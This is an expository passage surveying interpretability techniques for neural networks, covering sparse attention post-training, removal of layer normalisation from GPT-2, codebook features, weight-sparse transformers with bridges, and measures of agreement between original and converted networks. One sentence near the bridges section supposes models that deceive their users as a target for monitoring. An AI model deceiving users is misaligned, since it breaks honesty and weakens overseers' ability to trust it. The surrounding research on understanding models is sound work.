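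In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) measure how uncertain a language model's concept labels are, with statistical guarantees, and account for this uncertainty when training the bottleneck. This should help where the labelling model is unsure. It would help less where the model is confidently wrong, for example if it labels every picture of water as containing a boat.

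The strongest evidence that concept names can be meaningful comes from a user study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues. In nine cases like the tables with dogs, 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for one class and chose which ones to remove. They didn't know the hidden flaw in the training data and couldn't see the accuracy. On average, they removed between three and four concepts per case, in about 34 seconds.

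| Edit to the concept bottleneck | Accuracy on the affected class (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0 |
| Random removal of as many concepts | 60.4 |
| Removal by participants | 71.9 |
| Best removal, chosen with the test data | 74.0 |
| Fine-tuning on test-like data | 82.4 |

Choosing concepts by name gained almost 10 points, and all 30 participants improved the average accuracy. If the names had been arbitrary, choosing by name should have worked no better than choosing at random. The concepts were CLIP text embeddings applied to CLIP's own image encoder, which is designed to match images to text, so the result is weaker evidence about concepts that a bottleneck learns from shifted images or from another model's labels.

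## Making a language model's attention sparse after training

Concept layers do not make the backbone easier to interpret. For language models, researchers have also tried to simplify the backbone, starting with attention, which moves information between tokens.

### Attention edges and circuits

In a text generator such as GPT-2, each token can take information from itself and from earlier tokens. Every layer has several attention heads, and each head computes its own weights for how much one token takes from another. Each token-to-token connection within a head is called an attention edge. A 64-token text has 2,080 possible edges per head, or about 300,000 across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Every edge has a nonzero weight, because softmax, the function that computes the weights, never outputs exactly zero.

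To explain one behaviour, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence, researchers look for its circuit, the set of parts responsible for it. Circuits are hard to read when thousands of edges, the connections between parts, each contribute a little. Suppose a model scores the right next word 4 points above a wrong one. A researcher can inspect every edge if ten contribute 0.4 each. But if 4,000 edges contribute 0.001 each, removing any one has no visible effect, and it takes 3,600 to account for 90% of the gap.

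Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that ordinary training gives a model no incentive to use simple algorithms. They trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one with a penalty on attention edges. Both learned to add correctly, but the ordinary one spread information about each digit over all positions. In the penalised one, each answer digit attended to the digits it depends on, then to the carry if there was one.

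In earlier work, *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues found only a weak relationship between an input token and the model's internal vector at the same position, whether or not the attention was sparse. A large attention weight on a position is therefore weak evidence that the word there mattered. Draye and colleagues instead remove attention edges to leave fewer parts to test, then measure what each remaining part does by changing it.

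### A gate on every edge

Their method gives every edge a gate that is either open or closed. For each token, an attention head computes a query vector q, and for each token it could attend to, a key vector k. The product q·k is the score from which softmax computes the attention weight. Draye and colleagues use the same score to set the probability that the gate is open, with σ again squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1:

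P(open) = σ(q·k)

At each step, the program draws every gate at random with its own probability and multiplies the attention weight by the result, 1 or 0. Here is an example with three earlier tokens and vectors of length 64, the size in GPT-2, for which softmax first divides the scores by 8:

| Token | Score q·k | Attention weight | Probability that the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
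| B | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| C | −4 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Training penalises the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of the last column, about 1.47. If only A's gate opens, the head outputs 0.48 times A's value vector, because the remaining weights are not rescaled to add up to 1. A closed gate blocks the edge completely, whereas penalising the attention weights directly would only make them small, and information could still pass.

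The gates need no new parameters, so the trained weights load unchanged, but the model's output changes at first. This is because the gates depend on the absolute size of the scores, while softmax depends only on the differences between them. If all three scores were 5 lower, the attention weights would stay the same, but the gate probabilities would fall to 0.12, 0.007 and 0.0001. The original training did not constrain the scores' absolute level. Adding a constant inside σ would open all gates at the start, but Draye and colleagues found this unnecessary because the models recovered within a small number of steps.

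The researchers reject the simpler design of keeping a fixed number of edges for each token, because the right number is hard to choose and varies across heads and contexts.

### Accuracy as a constraint

The conversions described so far change the network, fine-tune it and then measure how much accuracy is left. Draye and colleagues choose the acceptable loss in advance and let training find out how many edges the model can do without:

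minimise Σₗ E|Aₗ| subject to CE ≤ τ

E|Aₗ| is the expected number of open gates in layer l, CE is the cross-entropy loss for predicting the next token, and τ is the target for that loss. To solve this by gradient descent, they add a multiplier λ:

max over λ > 0, min over the weights: Σₗ E|Aₗ| + λ(CE − τ)

Training alternates between updating the weights, which lowers the expression, and updating λ, which raises it. When the loss is above the target, CE − τ is positive and λ grows. This gives prediction errors more weight relative to open gates, so the model recovers its accuracy, reopening gates if necessary. When the loss is below the target, λ shrinks and the pressure to close gates increases. In the OLMo-7B run, the loss jumped at around step 100,000, and the pressure to close gates eased automatically until the model had recovered.

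The gate and the constraint both come from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), a transformer that predicts how objects in a scene will move. With a fixed penalty, the result depended heavily on the penalty's strength, and too strong a penalty removed every connection. Lei and colleagues therefore set the target loss to that of a fully connected model and started with a high λ, so that pruning began only once the predictions were good enough.

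Researchers still have to choose the target, and a looser one speeds up training but may harm the model. The constraint also covers only the average loss on the training text, so a rare ability can get worse without changing the average much. Draye and colleagues added a second loss that keeps the model's output probabilities close to the original's, which also made training more stable.

### What the sparse models kept

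The researchers converted GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, and OLMo-7B, with about 7 billion. GPT-2 trained on 64-token texts for seven days on a single H100 GPU, and OLMo on 512-token texts for 14 days. For OLMo they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains smaller matrices added to them.

| Model | Original loss | Target | Final loss | Edges kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
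| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22 |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44 |

The final losses are slightly higher than the originals, and perplexity rises by about 2% for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo. But the original models had no extra training, and GPT-2 would probably have improved with another 1.2 million steps on the same web text, so sparsity may have raised its loss by more than the table shows. This matters less for OLMo because its extra training used the same dataset as its original training.

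The two models' percentages are not comparable because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the text's length. Counting only edges to the same or earlier tokens, GPT-2 keeps between four and five edges per head for a text of 64 tokens, while OLMo keeps about 580 for 512 tokens. OLMo therefore keeps roughly one edge per token in each head, about 16 times as many as GPT-2. A sparse GPT-2 trained on longer texts might also need more edges per token.

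Draye and colleagues compared the original and sparse versions of OLMo on a range of the benchmarks that its developers had used. They present the scores in a chart and describe the sparse model as comparable to the original across all tasks, which does not rule out small losses on individual ones.

A preliminary test on longer texts has a better baseline, because the researchers fine-tuned both an ordinary and a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B on the same 5 billion tokens, with texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its edges. On finding a sentence hidden in a long text, the ordinary model scored 0.918 and the sparse one 0.919. On retrieving a hidden passkey, they scored 0.925 and 0.922. Both tasks suit sparse attention, since the answer is in one place. Tasks that combine information from many parts of a text would be harder, and Draye and colleagues leave these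 for future work.

Some of the closed edges probably carried little useful information. In the original GPT-2, much of the attention in the later layers goes to the marker at the start of the text. Softmax weights have to add up to 1, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. Gates let it attend to nothing. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the marker drops sharply after the first three layers and is close to zero from the sixth layer on.

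### Smaller circuits

To find a circuit, Draye and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ in one detail that changes which answers are right. For example, one prompt describes an event that lasted "from the year 1363 to 13", and the other replaces 1363 with 1301. They measured how much each head contributes to the right answer by replacing its activations in the first prompt with those from the second. They then ranked the heads by contribution, kept the top ones, froze the rest, and counted how many they needed to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. They did the same for edges.

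The clearest case is a copying task. The prompt gives a string of letters, then repeats all but the last letter, which the model must supply. The original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads for this, and the sparse version needed nine. In those nine, each token attends to a single earlier token at a fixed distance. This is the known pattern of induction heads, which find the previous occurrence of a sequence and copy what followed it.

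On the other tasks, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. GPT-2 was tested on the task with the years and on naming the person who received a gift. OLMo was tested on a longer version of the gift task and on completing the documentation of a Python function. Ranking the heads and edges once for a whole task, instead of for each prompt, gave similar results.

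The reduction in circuit edges is less surprising given that GPT-2 as a whole has about 450 times fewer open edges than before, and OLMo about 230 times fewer. A circuit now takes up a larger share of the edges that remain. The smaller drop in the number of heads is better evidence that the computation became more concentrated, although a head with no open edges can't be part of a circuit. The tasks are also simple, with single-token answers.

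Even a sparse circuit does not fully explain a behaviour. The 90% threshold leaves out part of the behaviour by design, and the method closes only attention edges, so the computation within each position, in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), is as complicated as before. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that parts of the model outside the circuit may handle unusual cases. The circuit also describes the converted model rather than the original, and the two models' most important heads overlap by only 40–50%.

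### Why a head attends where it does

Attributions that hold the attention weights fixed, as in B-cos networks, can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) address this by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features, which are patterns of activation that often have a recognisable meaning. They add these explanations to attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other as the model produces an answer.

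In such a graph, a single link between two features can run through dozens of attention heads. Draye and colleagues built graphs for both versions of GPT-2 using a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the model's MLPs with features that are mostly inactive. Over ten graphs, the sparse model required 16.1 times fewer edges and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the influence along a link. Finding which heads carried the links took minutes per graph instead of hours, because closed edges contribute exactly zero and the program can skip them.

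For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the features for "large" link directly to the answer "small". In the sparse model, five edges carry 80% of this influence, each in a different head and all running from the word "large" to the end of the prompt, while the original model needs more than 40 heads. The researchers traced the strength of these five edges to keys from features for "large" and for opposites, and to queries mainly from features that respond to text in quotation marks.

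The evidence comes only from GPT-2, because training a transcoder for OLMo-7B was too expensive. Barez and colleagues also note that transcoders only approximate the MLPs, so a graph may cover only part of the mechanism.

### Training the weights and the gates together

The weights change while the gates close, so the model may have adapted to the gates it was given, and the surviving edges may not be the ones that always mattered. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) tested this with gates that have their own small set of weights. When a language model with 31 million weights was trained together with its gates, it reached a perplexity of 48.7 with learned gates and 49.8 with random ones, compared with 37.3 without gates. When the trained model was frozen and only the gates learned, perplexity was 37.3 with learned gates and 46.9 with random ones.

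In Qwen3-1.7B, the advantage of learned gates shrank as more layers could adapt:

| Attention layers allowed to train (of 28) | Perplexity, learned gates | Perplexity, random gates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.71 | 42.26 |
| 2 | 10.13 | 23.07 |
| 4 | 10.03 | 21.04 |
| 8 | 10.48 | 17.40 |

Learned gates were still clearly better than random ones with eight trainable layers. The experiments are small, though, and they differ from sparse post-training, which uses the model's own queries and keys as gates and closes far more edges. Draye and colleagues' models got only 2% to 5% worse in perplexity, whereas the small model trained together with its gates was about 30% worse than the one without gates, so Draye and colleagues' gates are probably better than random ones. Training a second copy with random gates and the same number of open edges would measure how much the choice of edges matters.

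It is also unknown, as Draye and colleagues note, whether a model trained with sparse attention from the start would have different or simpler circuits.

### Shrinking one circuit at a time

A follow-up, *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, August 2026), trains the model directly to shrink its circuit for one chosen behaviour. Its edges connect components, such as one head to a later one, rather than tokens, so the two methods' edge counts are not comparable.

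In each round, the method ranks the remaining connections by importance, cuts the least important 30%, and trains a small LoRA adapter until the model's output through the remaining connections matches the original's. It keeps the cut only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity on separate text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise it undoes the round and tries a cut half as large. Senthil Kumar chose to undo bad cuts because accuracy often holds steady for many rounds and then collapses after a single cut.

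The comparison covered four behaviours in each of eight models with up to 4 billion weights. In 30 of the 32 cases, the circuits were smaller than those the best existing search found in the unchanged models, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same rounds without changing any weights gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so the reduction comes mainly from training rather than from a better search. Training the gates and adapter together, without the rounds, failed to find a valid circuit in 20 cases.

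Nineteen of the circuits were small enough to test every subset of their connections, and 11 of them had no smaller subset that still worked. This test is infeasible for larger circuits, since 13 connections have 8,192 subsets and each further connection doubles the number.

Condensation makes only the chosen behaviour easier to trace, while sparse attention simplifies the whole model. Condensation also degraded the model more than its own limit would lead one to expect. Perplexity rose by a median of 9% on WikiText-2, a dataset not used to accept or reject cuts.

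## Removing or replacing other parts of a trained language model

Sparse attention changes only how information moves between tokens. Other researchers have removed the normalisation layers or replaced the activations, and a team at OpenAI has trained a second, sparser network to help explain the first.

### Why layer normalisation hinders analysis

Each attention head and MLP in a transformer adds its output to a running vector for each token. At the end, the model computes a score for every possible next token from this vector. If that last step were linear, each score would be a sum of contributions, one from each component, that a researcher could inspect separately.

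Layer normalisation prevents this. Before a component reads the vector x, and again before the final scores, the model computes

(x − μ)/σ × γ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, and γ and β are trained numbers. All the steps except the division by σ are linear, and a researcher can merge them into the neighbouring layers. But σ depends on everything that earlier components added to x.

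Suppose the vector has four entries and the model reads the score for "dog" from the first one, after dividing by the vector's standard deviation. Head A writes (2, −2, 0, 0) and head B writes (0, 0, 2, −2). Their sum has a standard deviation of 2, so the score is 2/2 = 1. Without head B, the standard deviation would be 1.41 and the score would be 2/1.41 = 1.41. Head B lowered the score by 0.41 although it wrote nothing into the first entry.

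The usual workaround is to hold σ fixed at its value for the current text, as Wang and colleagues also do for B-cos explanations. Head B in the example then gets a score of zero. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) describes two more problems with the division. Researchers have to approximate the division to split the model into separate paths, and nobody knew whether it played an important part in the model's computation.

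### Taking it out one layer at a time

Heimersheim replaced σ, the standard deviation that layer normalization divides by, with a constant in GPT-2 small. The constant was the average of σ over 16 texts. Earlier work had found that σ varies little from text to text, except at the first token and at the marker that separates texts, where it is much larger. But when he replaced σ in every layer at once, the model never recovered. Its loss stayed far above 20 or the calculation broke down. GPT-2 small normally has a loss of about 3, and a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8.

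Changing one layer at a time worked. The loss jumped after each change, sometimes to about 20, and a few steps of fine-tuning brought it back down. Heimersheim also split the normalisation before each attention layer in two, because the part that feeds the value vectors was more sensitive than the part that feeds the queries and keys. The first token and the marker kept their own, larger constant until near the end. The whole procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU.

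Baroni, Schaeffer, Heimersheim and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. They removed the normalisation before the MLPs first, then before the queries and keys, then before the values, and finally before the output scores. GPT-2 XL required 145 separate removals, mostly four to six training steps apart. They took each constant from the model's activations at the moment of removal, because σ drifts during fine-tuning.

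An early version of this procedure worked only for GPT-2 small. Without the division, tokens with very long vectors can cause sudden spikes in the gradients, so the team added an auxiliary loss that pushes σ towards the same value at every position:

λ × average of (σ − σ̂)²

The target σ̂ is the average standard deviation over the batch, excluding the first token and the marker. For example, if three tokens have standard deviations of 4, 5 and 9, the target is 6, the squared differences are 4, 1 and 9, and the penalty is their average, about 4.7. λ, between 0.01 and 0.1 depending on the model, controls how much weight the penalty gets relative to next-token prediction. The team applied the penalty only at the point just before the output scores, because the vectors for all positions pass through it.

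The larger models still needed a lot of tuning. Gradients sometimes exploded, usually while the team was removing the normalisation before the values, and some runs failed completely.

### What the removal cost

Baroni and colleagues compared each converted model with the original and with a control, the same GPT-2 fine-tuned for the same number of steps with its normalisation intact. They fine-tuned on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Their second test set was a filtered version of the Pile, a more varied collection that includes code and legal documents. Arya and colleagues used the same kind of fine-tuned control for image classifiers.

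| GPT-2 size | Test text | Original loss | Control loss | Loss without normalisation | Gap to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | OpenWebText | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | OpenWebText | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | OpenWebText | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | OpenWebText | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |
| Small | Filtered Pile | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 |
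| Medium | Filtered Pile | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 |
| Large | Filtered Pile | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 |
| XL | Filtered Pile | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 |

On OpenWebText, every converted model beat its original, but the control beat both, so the improvement came from the extra training on this kind of text. On the Pile, comparing a converted model with its original overstates the harm from removing normalisation. The converted GPT-2 Large was 0.081 worse than the original, but the control was also 0.073 worse because it had shifted towards web pages. Removing normalisation itself raised perplexity by between 1% and 7%, depending on the model and the text.

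Baroni and colleagues expected longer fine-tuning to close the gap to the control, but the gap stayed about the same however long they trained. They conclude that normalisation gives a small, lasting benefit that further training can't replace. In the 2024 experiment, the gap on the Pile was 0.05, and Heimersheim estimated that a GPT-2 with 93 million weights instead of 117 million would lose about as much. He doesn't expect anyone to accept this loss in a commercial model. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, was 29.5%, compared with 30.0% for the control. Random guessing scores 25%, so the test has little room to show a loss.

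Removing normalisation caused a rare but severe failure in GPT-2 XL. On the unfiltered Pile, the model's average loss was 130, although its median loss per token was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. The high average came from three of the 10,000 texts, which contained characters such as tabs and page breaks in combinations that the fine-tuning data lacked. The loss on single tokens in these texts reached 5 million. Normalisation fixes the length of the final vector, which limits how high or low any score can go. Without it, an unusual input can produce a vector of almost any length, and a wrong token can score far above the correct one.

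Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL took a modest 26 GPU-hours, compared with 14 for the control. GPT-2 XL has about 12 times as many weights as GPT-2 small but needed only 800 steps, compared with 300. The team takes this as a sign that larger models are feasible, but it tried no newer model family.

### Which analyses became more exact

The clearest gain was in direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each component adds to a token's score by holding σ fixed. The true direct effect is how much the score changes when a researcher subtracts the component's output from the final vector and recomputes σ. For head B in the example, the estimate is 0 and the true effect is −0.41. Baroni and colleagues compared the two for every attention head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 texts. The estimates were off by 49% of the average true effect in the original model, 58% in the control and 0% in the converted model.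 The converted model's error has to be zero because both of its calculations divide by the same constant.

The errors in the original model qualify Heimersheim's 2024 suggestion that freezing σ in ordinary models probably doesn't hide important behaviour. He reasoned that GPT-2 can learn to do without the division. But a model that can learn this may still use the division, and an error of half the true effect matters when ranking individual heads.

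Removing layer normalisation did not make attribution patching more accurate, although many researchers had blamed normalisation for the method's errors. Replacing a component's activations with those from another prompt, as Draye and colleagues did, takes a separate run of the model for each component. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these replacements from a single backward pass, by assuming that the output changes in proportion to the activation. On 480 prompts that ask the model to name the person who received something, its errors were about as large without normalisation as with it. Other non-linear parts of the model, such as the softmax in attention, probably cause most of the errors.

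The converted models also helped settle what normalisation does in GPT-2. Some neurons in the last MLP, known as confidence neurons, affect all the token scores about equally. Like head B, they work by changing the divisor σ. A larger σ shrinks all the scores and makes the model less sure of its prediction. Replacing the activation of any of the three strongest confidence neurons with its average increased the loss in GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the converted model.

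The converted models are therefore overconfident. The entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions, which is lower when the model is more confident, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, which lies outside the confidence interval it reports.) The team suspects that losing the confidence neurons explains only part of the overconfidence.

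Conversion also changed the models' internal workings in other ways. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector for the first token normally grows to a length of about 3,600, several times that of other tokens, but in the converted model it stays between 300 and 500. The share of heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55% to 45%. Heimersheim proposes studying the converted GPT-2 in its own right, as a capable language model that is easier to analyze. It is still unclear whether findings about it also hold for the original, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution.

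### Codebook features

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) replaces activations with sums of learned vectors called codes. It places a codebook, a list of typically 10,000 codes, after each attention head or MLP. The model finds the k codes closest in direction to the activation and passes on their sum instead.

Suppose the codebook has the codes (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (2, 2), and k is 2. For the activation (3, 1), the codes with the highest cosines are (2, 0) and (2, 2), so the network passes on their sum, (4, 2). The activation (6, 2) points in the same direction, so it also becomes (4, 2). Each code is either on or off, and later layers receive only the sum of the active codes from that component. With k = 8 and 10,000 codes, a codebook can pass on at most 91 bits per token, while an ordinary activation of 1,024 numbers stored at 16 bits each holds 16,384 bits.

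The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models and the codes together to predict the next token. An extra loss kept the codes close to the activations they replaced. Without it, the codes would have grown during training, because cosine similarity ignores length.

Fine-tuning the network was essential. When they froze a 24-layer model with 410 million weights and trained only the codes, it predicted 31.2% of next tokens correctly on Wikipedia text, compared with 46.2% when the network could adapt. For the same model, they also compared several codebook designs with ordinary fine-tuning on the same text:

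| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 410 million weights | 2.41 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 160 million weights | 2.72 | 46.8 |
| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7 |
| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4 |
| Codebooks on MLPs, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5 |
| Codebooks on MLPs, activation split into 16 parts | 2.57 | 48.5 |

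With eight codes per head, the model did about as well as an ordinary one less than half its size. Tamkin and colleagues describe the loss as modest. That description fits the results in the fourth and sixth rows better than those in the third.

Many codes had recognisable meanings. Some became active on months of the year, others on names beginning with B or on football. A code for fighting was less obvious, because it could become active on the word "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it. To compare codes with neurons, the researchers first trained a small model on sequences of two-digit numbers generated by a system with 100 known states. Codes that represented a state identified it with 97.1% precision on average, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same recall. Codes also did better than neurons on ordinary text, but that comparison favoured codes because the researchers had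 started with ones that looked easy to interpret.

Because a code is either on or off, a user can steer the model by switching one on. The researchers picked codes that seemed to represent a topic, activated them at every token, and counted how many of the generated texts mentioned the topic:

| Topic | No steering (%) | One code per codebook replaced (%) | All codes in a codebook replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
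| Video games | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Songs | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 texts per cell. A simple word-based classifier decided whether a text mentioned the topic, so the test doesn't measure how well the steered model writes. Still, the effect shows that these codes influence the output as well as occurring with the topic.

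Searching the codebooks slows the model down. The 410-million-weight version generated 14.8 tokens per second without codebooks, 4.6 with them, and 7.2 when a fast algorithm searched them. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) object that codebooks change the standard architecture substantially, which makes the model slower and less compatible with existing software. They instead add gates during training and remove them afterwards, leaving an ordinary transformer. This avoids the slowdown, but they trained their small models from scratch, so they did not show that the gates would work on an already trained network.

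Baroni and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders and transcoders were the most popular tools for this kind of analysis by 2025. Researchers usually train these tools on a frozen model, so the model keeps its speed and accuracy.

### Weight-sparse networks and bridges

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, went further than any of these conversions, but they trained new transformers on Python code instead of converting existing ones. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept shrank during the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so a researcher can read them one by one.

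The team measured readability on 20 small tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, freezing every deleted part at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model (one with few or no zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Each connection is a single nonzero weight, a much finer unit than the attention edges of Draye and colleagues.

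The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the tokens so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average, and long lists did make the model close nested lists wrongly. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

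According to Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that having to pretrain a new model is a downside, but the team accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean.

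Bridges connect this approach to a network that already exists. The team trains a new weight-sparse model alongside a trained dense one, with a pair of maps before each attention layer and each MLP. One map turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, keeping only the largest values, and the other is a linear map back. Besides predicting the next token, the training has three aims:

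- each map should predict the other model's activations accurately;
- if a text starts in the dense model and crosses to the sparse one partway through, the output should match the dense model's;
- the same should hold if it starts in the sparse model and crosses to the dense one.

Training covers only forward passes that switch once between dense and sparse layers. A network with L layers has 2^L possible mixtures of the two, and testing them all would take too long.

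The team tried bridges on a four-layer dense model. They found the part of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect in the other reported case, which tested whether a line of code should end in a colon. These are two hand-picked examples with a very small model, and the team calls the results preliminary.

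A bridged model is a readable companion to the dense network rather than a conversion of it. The dense network keeps its weights and accuracy, and its computation is as hard to follow as before. The explanation of a decision comes from the sparse model, which may reach the same answer in a different way. Using the sparse model to make the predictions would give a readable network but require more computation. To reduce the computation, the team suggests training a bridged model only on a narrow but important set of texts, such as those where a model might deceive its user.

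### Checking the circuits and the single weights

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the circuit experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three language tasks, but only two of the sparse models did on the third.

Drori also found that layer normalisation can make circuits look too small. Deleting most of a model shortens the final vector, so σ is smaller and dividing by it enlarges what remains. A few components that each push weakly towards the right word can then produce a strong prediction. In the example with heads A and B, deleting B raised the score from 1 to 1.41 without changing A. When Drori fixed σ at its values from the full model, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. It is unknown whether sparse models would still have a 16-fold advantage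 with σ fixed.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined individual weights instead of circuits. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short Python function that describes those places. They then tested the function by restoring the weight only where the function applies, which should undo most of the damage, and only everywhere else, which should undo little.

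For example, if the first test undoes 90% of the damage and the second undoes 20%, the score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 20%, which is 80%. A weight passes if its score is at least 75% and the function applies to no more than half of all tokens. The second condition is needed because a function that applied everywhere would pass the first test without describing anything. To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers repeated the test on ten fresh samples of text and required a reliably high average.

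| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on one fresh sample (%) | Nonzero weights that pass on ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model, Python code | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model, simple stories | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model, simple stories | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, varied text | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training text. The share of describable weights is about six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. OpenAI's model may owe part of its lead to Python, whose fixed keywords are easy to describe. For instance, one of the model's weights matters only at the words "import" and "from". The percentages also vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the functions, but the order of the four models was the same with every function-writing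 model tested.

Most weights failed the test even in the sparse models. Some of these weights may have a clear role that a short function of neighbouring tokens can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person. A weight that passes is only partly explained, because the function predicts when the weight matters but not what the weight computes.

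## Testing whether the explanations improved

Conversion changes the function a network computes, so the new explanations describe the converted network, not the original. Anyone converting a network needs to know how closely the two networks agree, and whether the new explanations describe the converted network better than a post-hoc method would.

### Agreement with the original network

Two networks with equal accuracy can disagree on many inputs because they can make mistakes on different ones. The original ResNet-18 classified 69.6% of ImageNet images correctly, and the version that Arya and colleagues converted reached 71.5%. With these accuracies, the two networks could disagree on anywhere from about 2% to 59% of the images. The rate would be about 2% if the converted network only corrected a few of the original's mistakes, and about 59% if both were right on only 41% of the images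 and gave different answers on all the rest.

This matters most when someone converts a network to explain decisions the original has already made. If the original flagged a scan and the converted network doesn't, the converted network's attributions can't explain the flag. Even if both flag it, they may do so for different reasons. In Draye and colleagues' sparse-attention experiments, the most important heads in the original and converted models overlapped by only 40–50%.

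The simplest measure of agreement is the share of inputs on which both networks choose the same class. A divergence compares their probabilities as well. The most common one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

Σ p × log(p/q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the original and the converted network give to a class, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the original gives two classes 0.51 and 0.49, and the converted network gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The prediction changes, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.9 and 0.1, the prediction stays the same, but the divergence is 0.31, so both measures are worth reporting.

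Many B-cos networks train with binary cross-entropy, so their class probabilities need not add up to 1. A divergence between their outputs and an ordinary network's therefore partly reflects the change of loss. Counting how often the two networks predict the same class avoids this problem.

Fine-tuning changes some decisions even without conversion, so an agreement figure needs a baseline. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) gives a useful example. It measures how much fine-tuning on images with missing patches changed the networks it tested. The probability of the correct class shifted by 0.049 on average for a ResNet-50 and by 0.028 for a VGG-16, compared with an average difference of 0.133 between the two architectures. GradCAM maps differed by 0.047 and 0.039 after fine-tuning, and by 0.193 between the architectures.

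Conversion papers rarely report how often the original and converted networks choose the same class. Arya and colleagues' main results cover accuracy, training time and localisation, but not this agreement. Wang and colleagues report how often each model calls a post toxic, which reveals only some of the changed decisions because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Draye and colleagues and Senthil Kumar both train the altered language model to match the original's outputs, which should increase agreement, but agreement still needs to be measured on new inputs.

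Published counts can sometimes be used to work out the minimum rate at which the original and converted models disagree. In the chest X-ray study, the ordinary ResNet-50 flagged 168 of every 1,000 images as pneumonia and the converted one flagged 306, so the two disagreed on at least 14% of images, although their accuracy differed by only three percentage points.

### Why a complete explanation can mispredict a deletion

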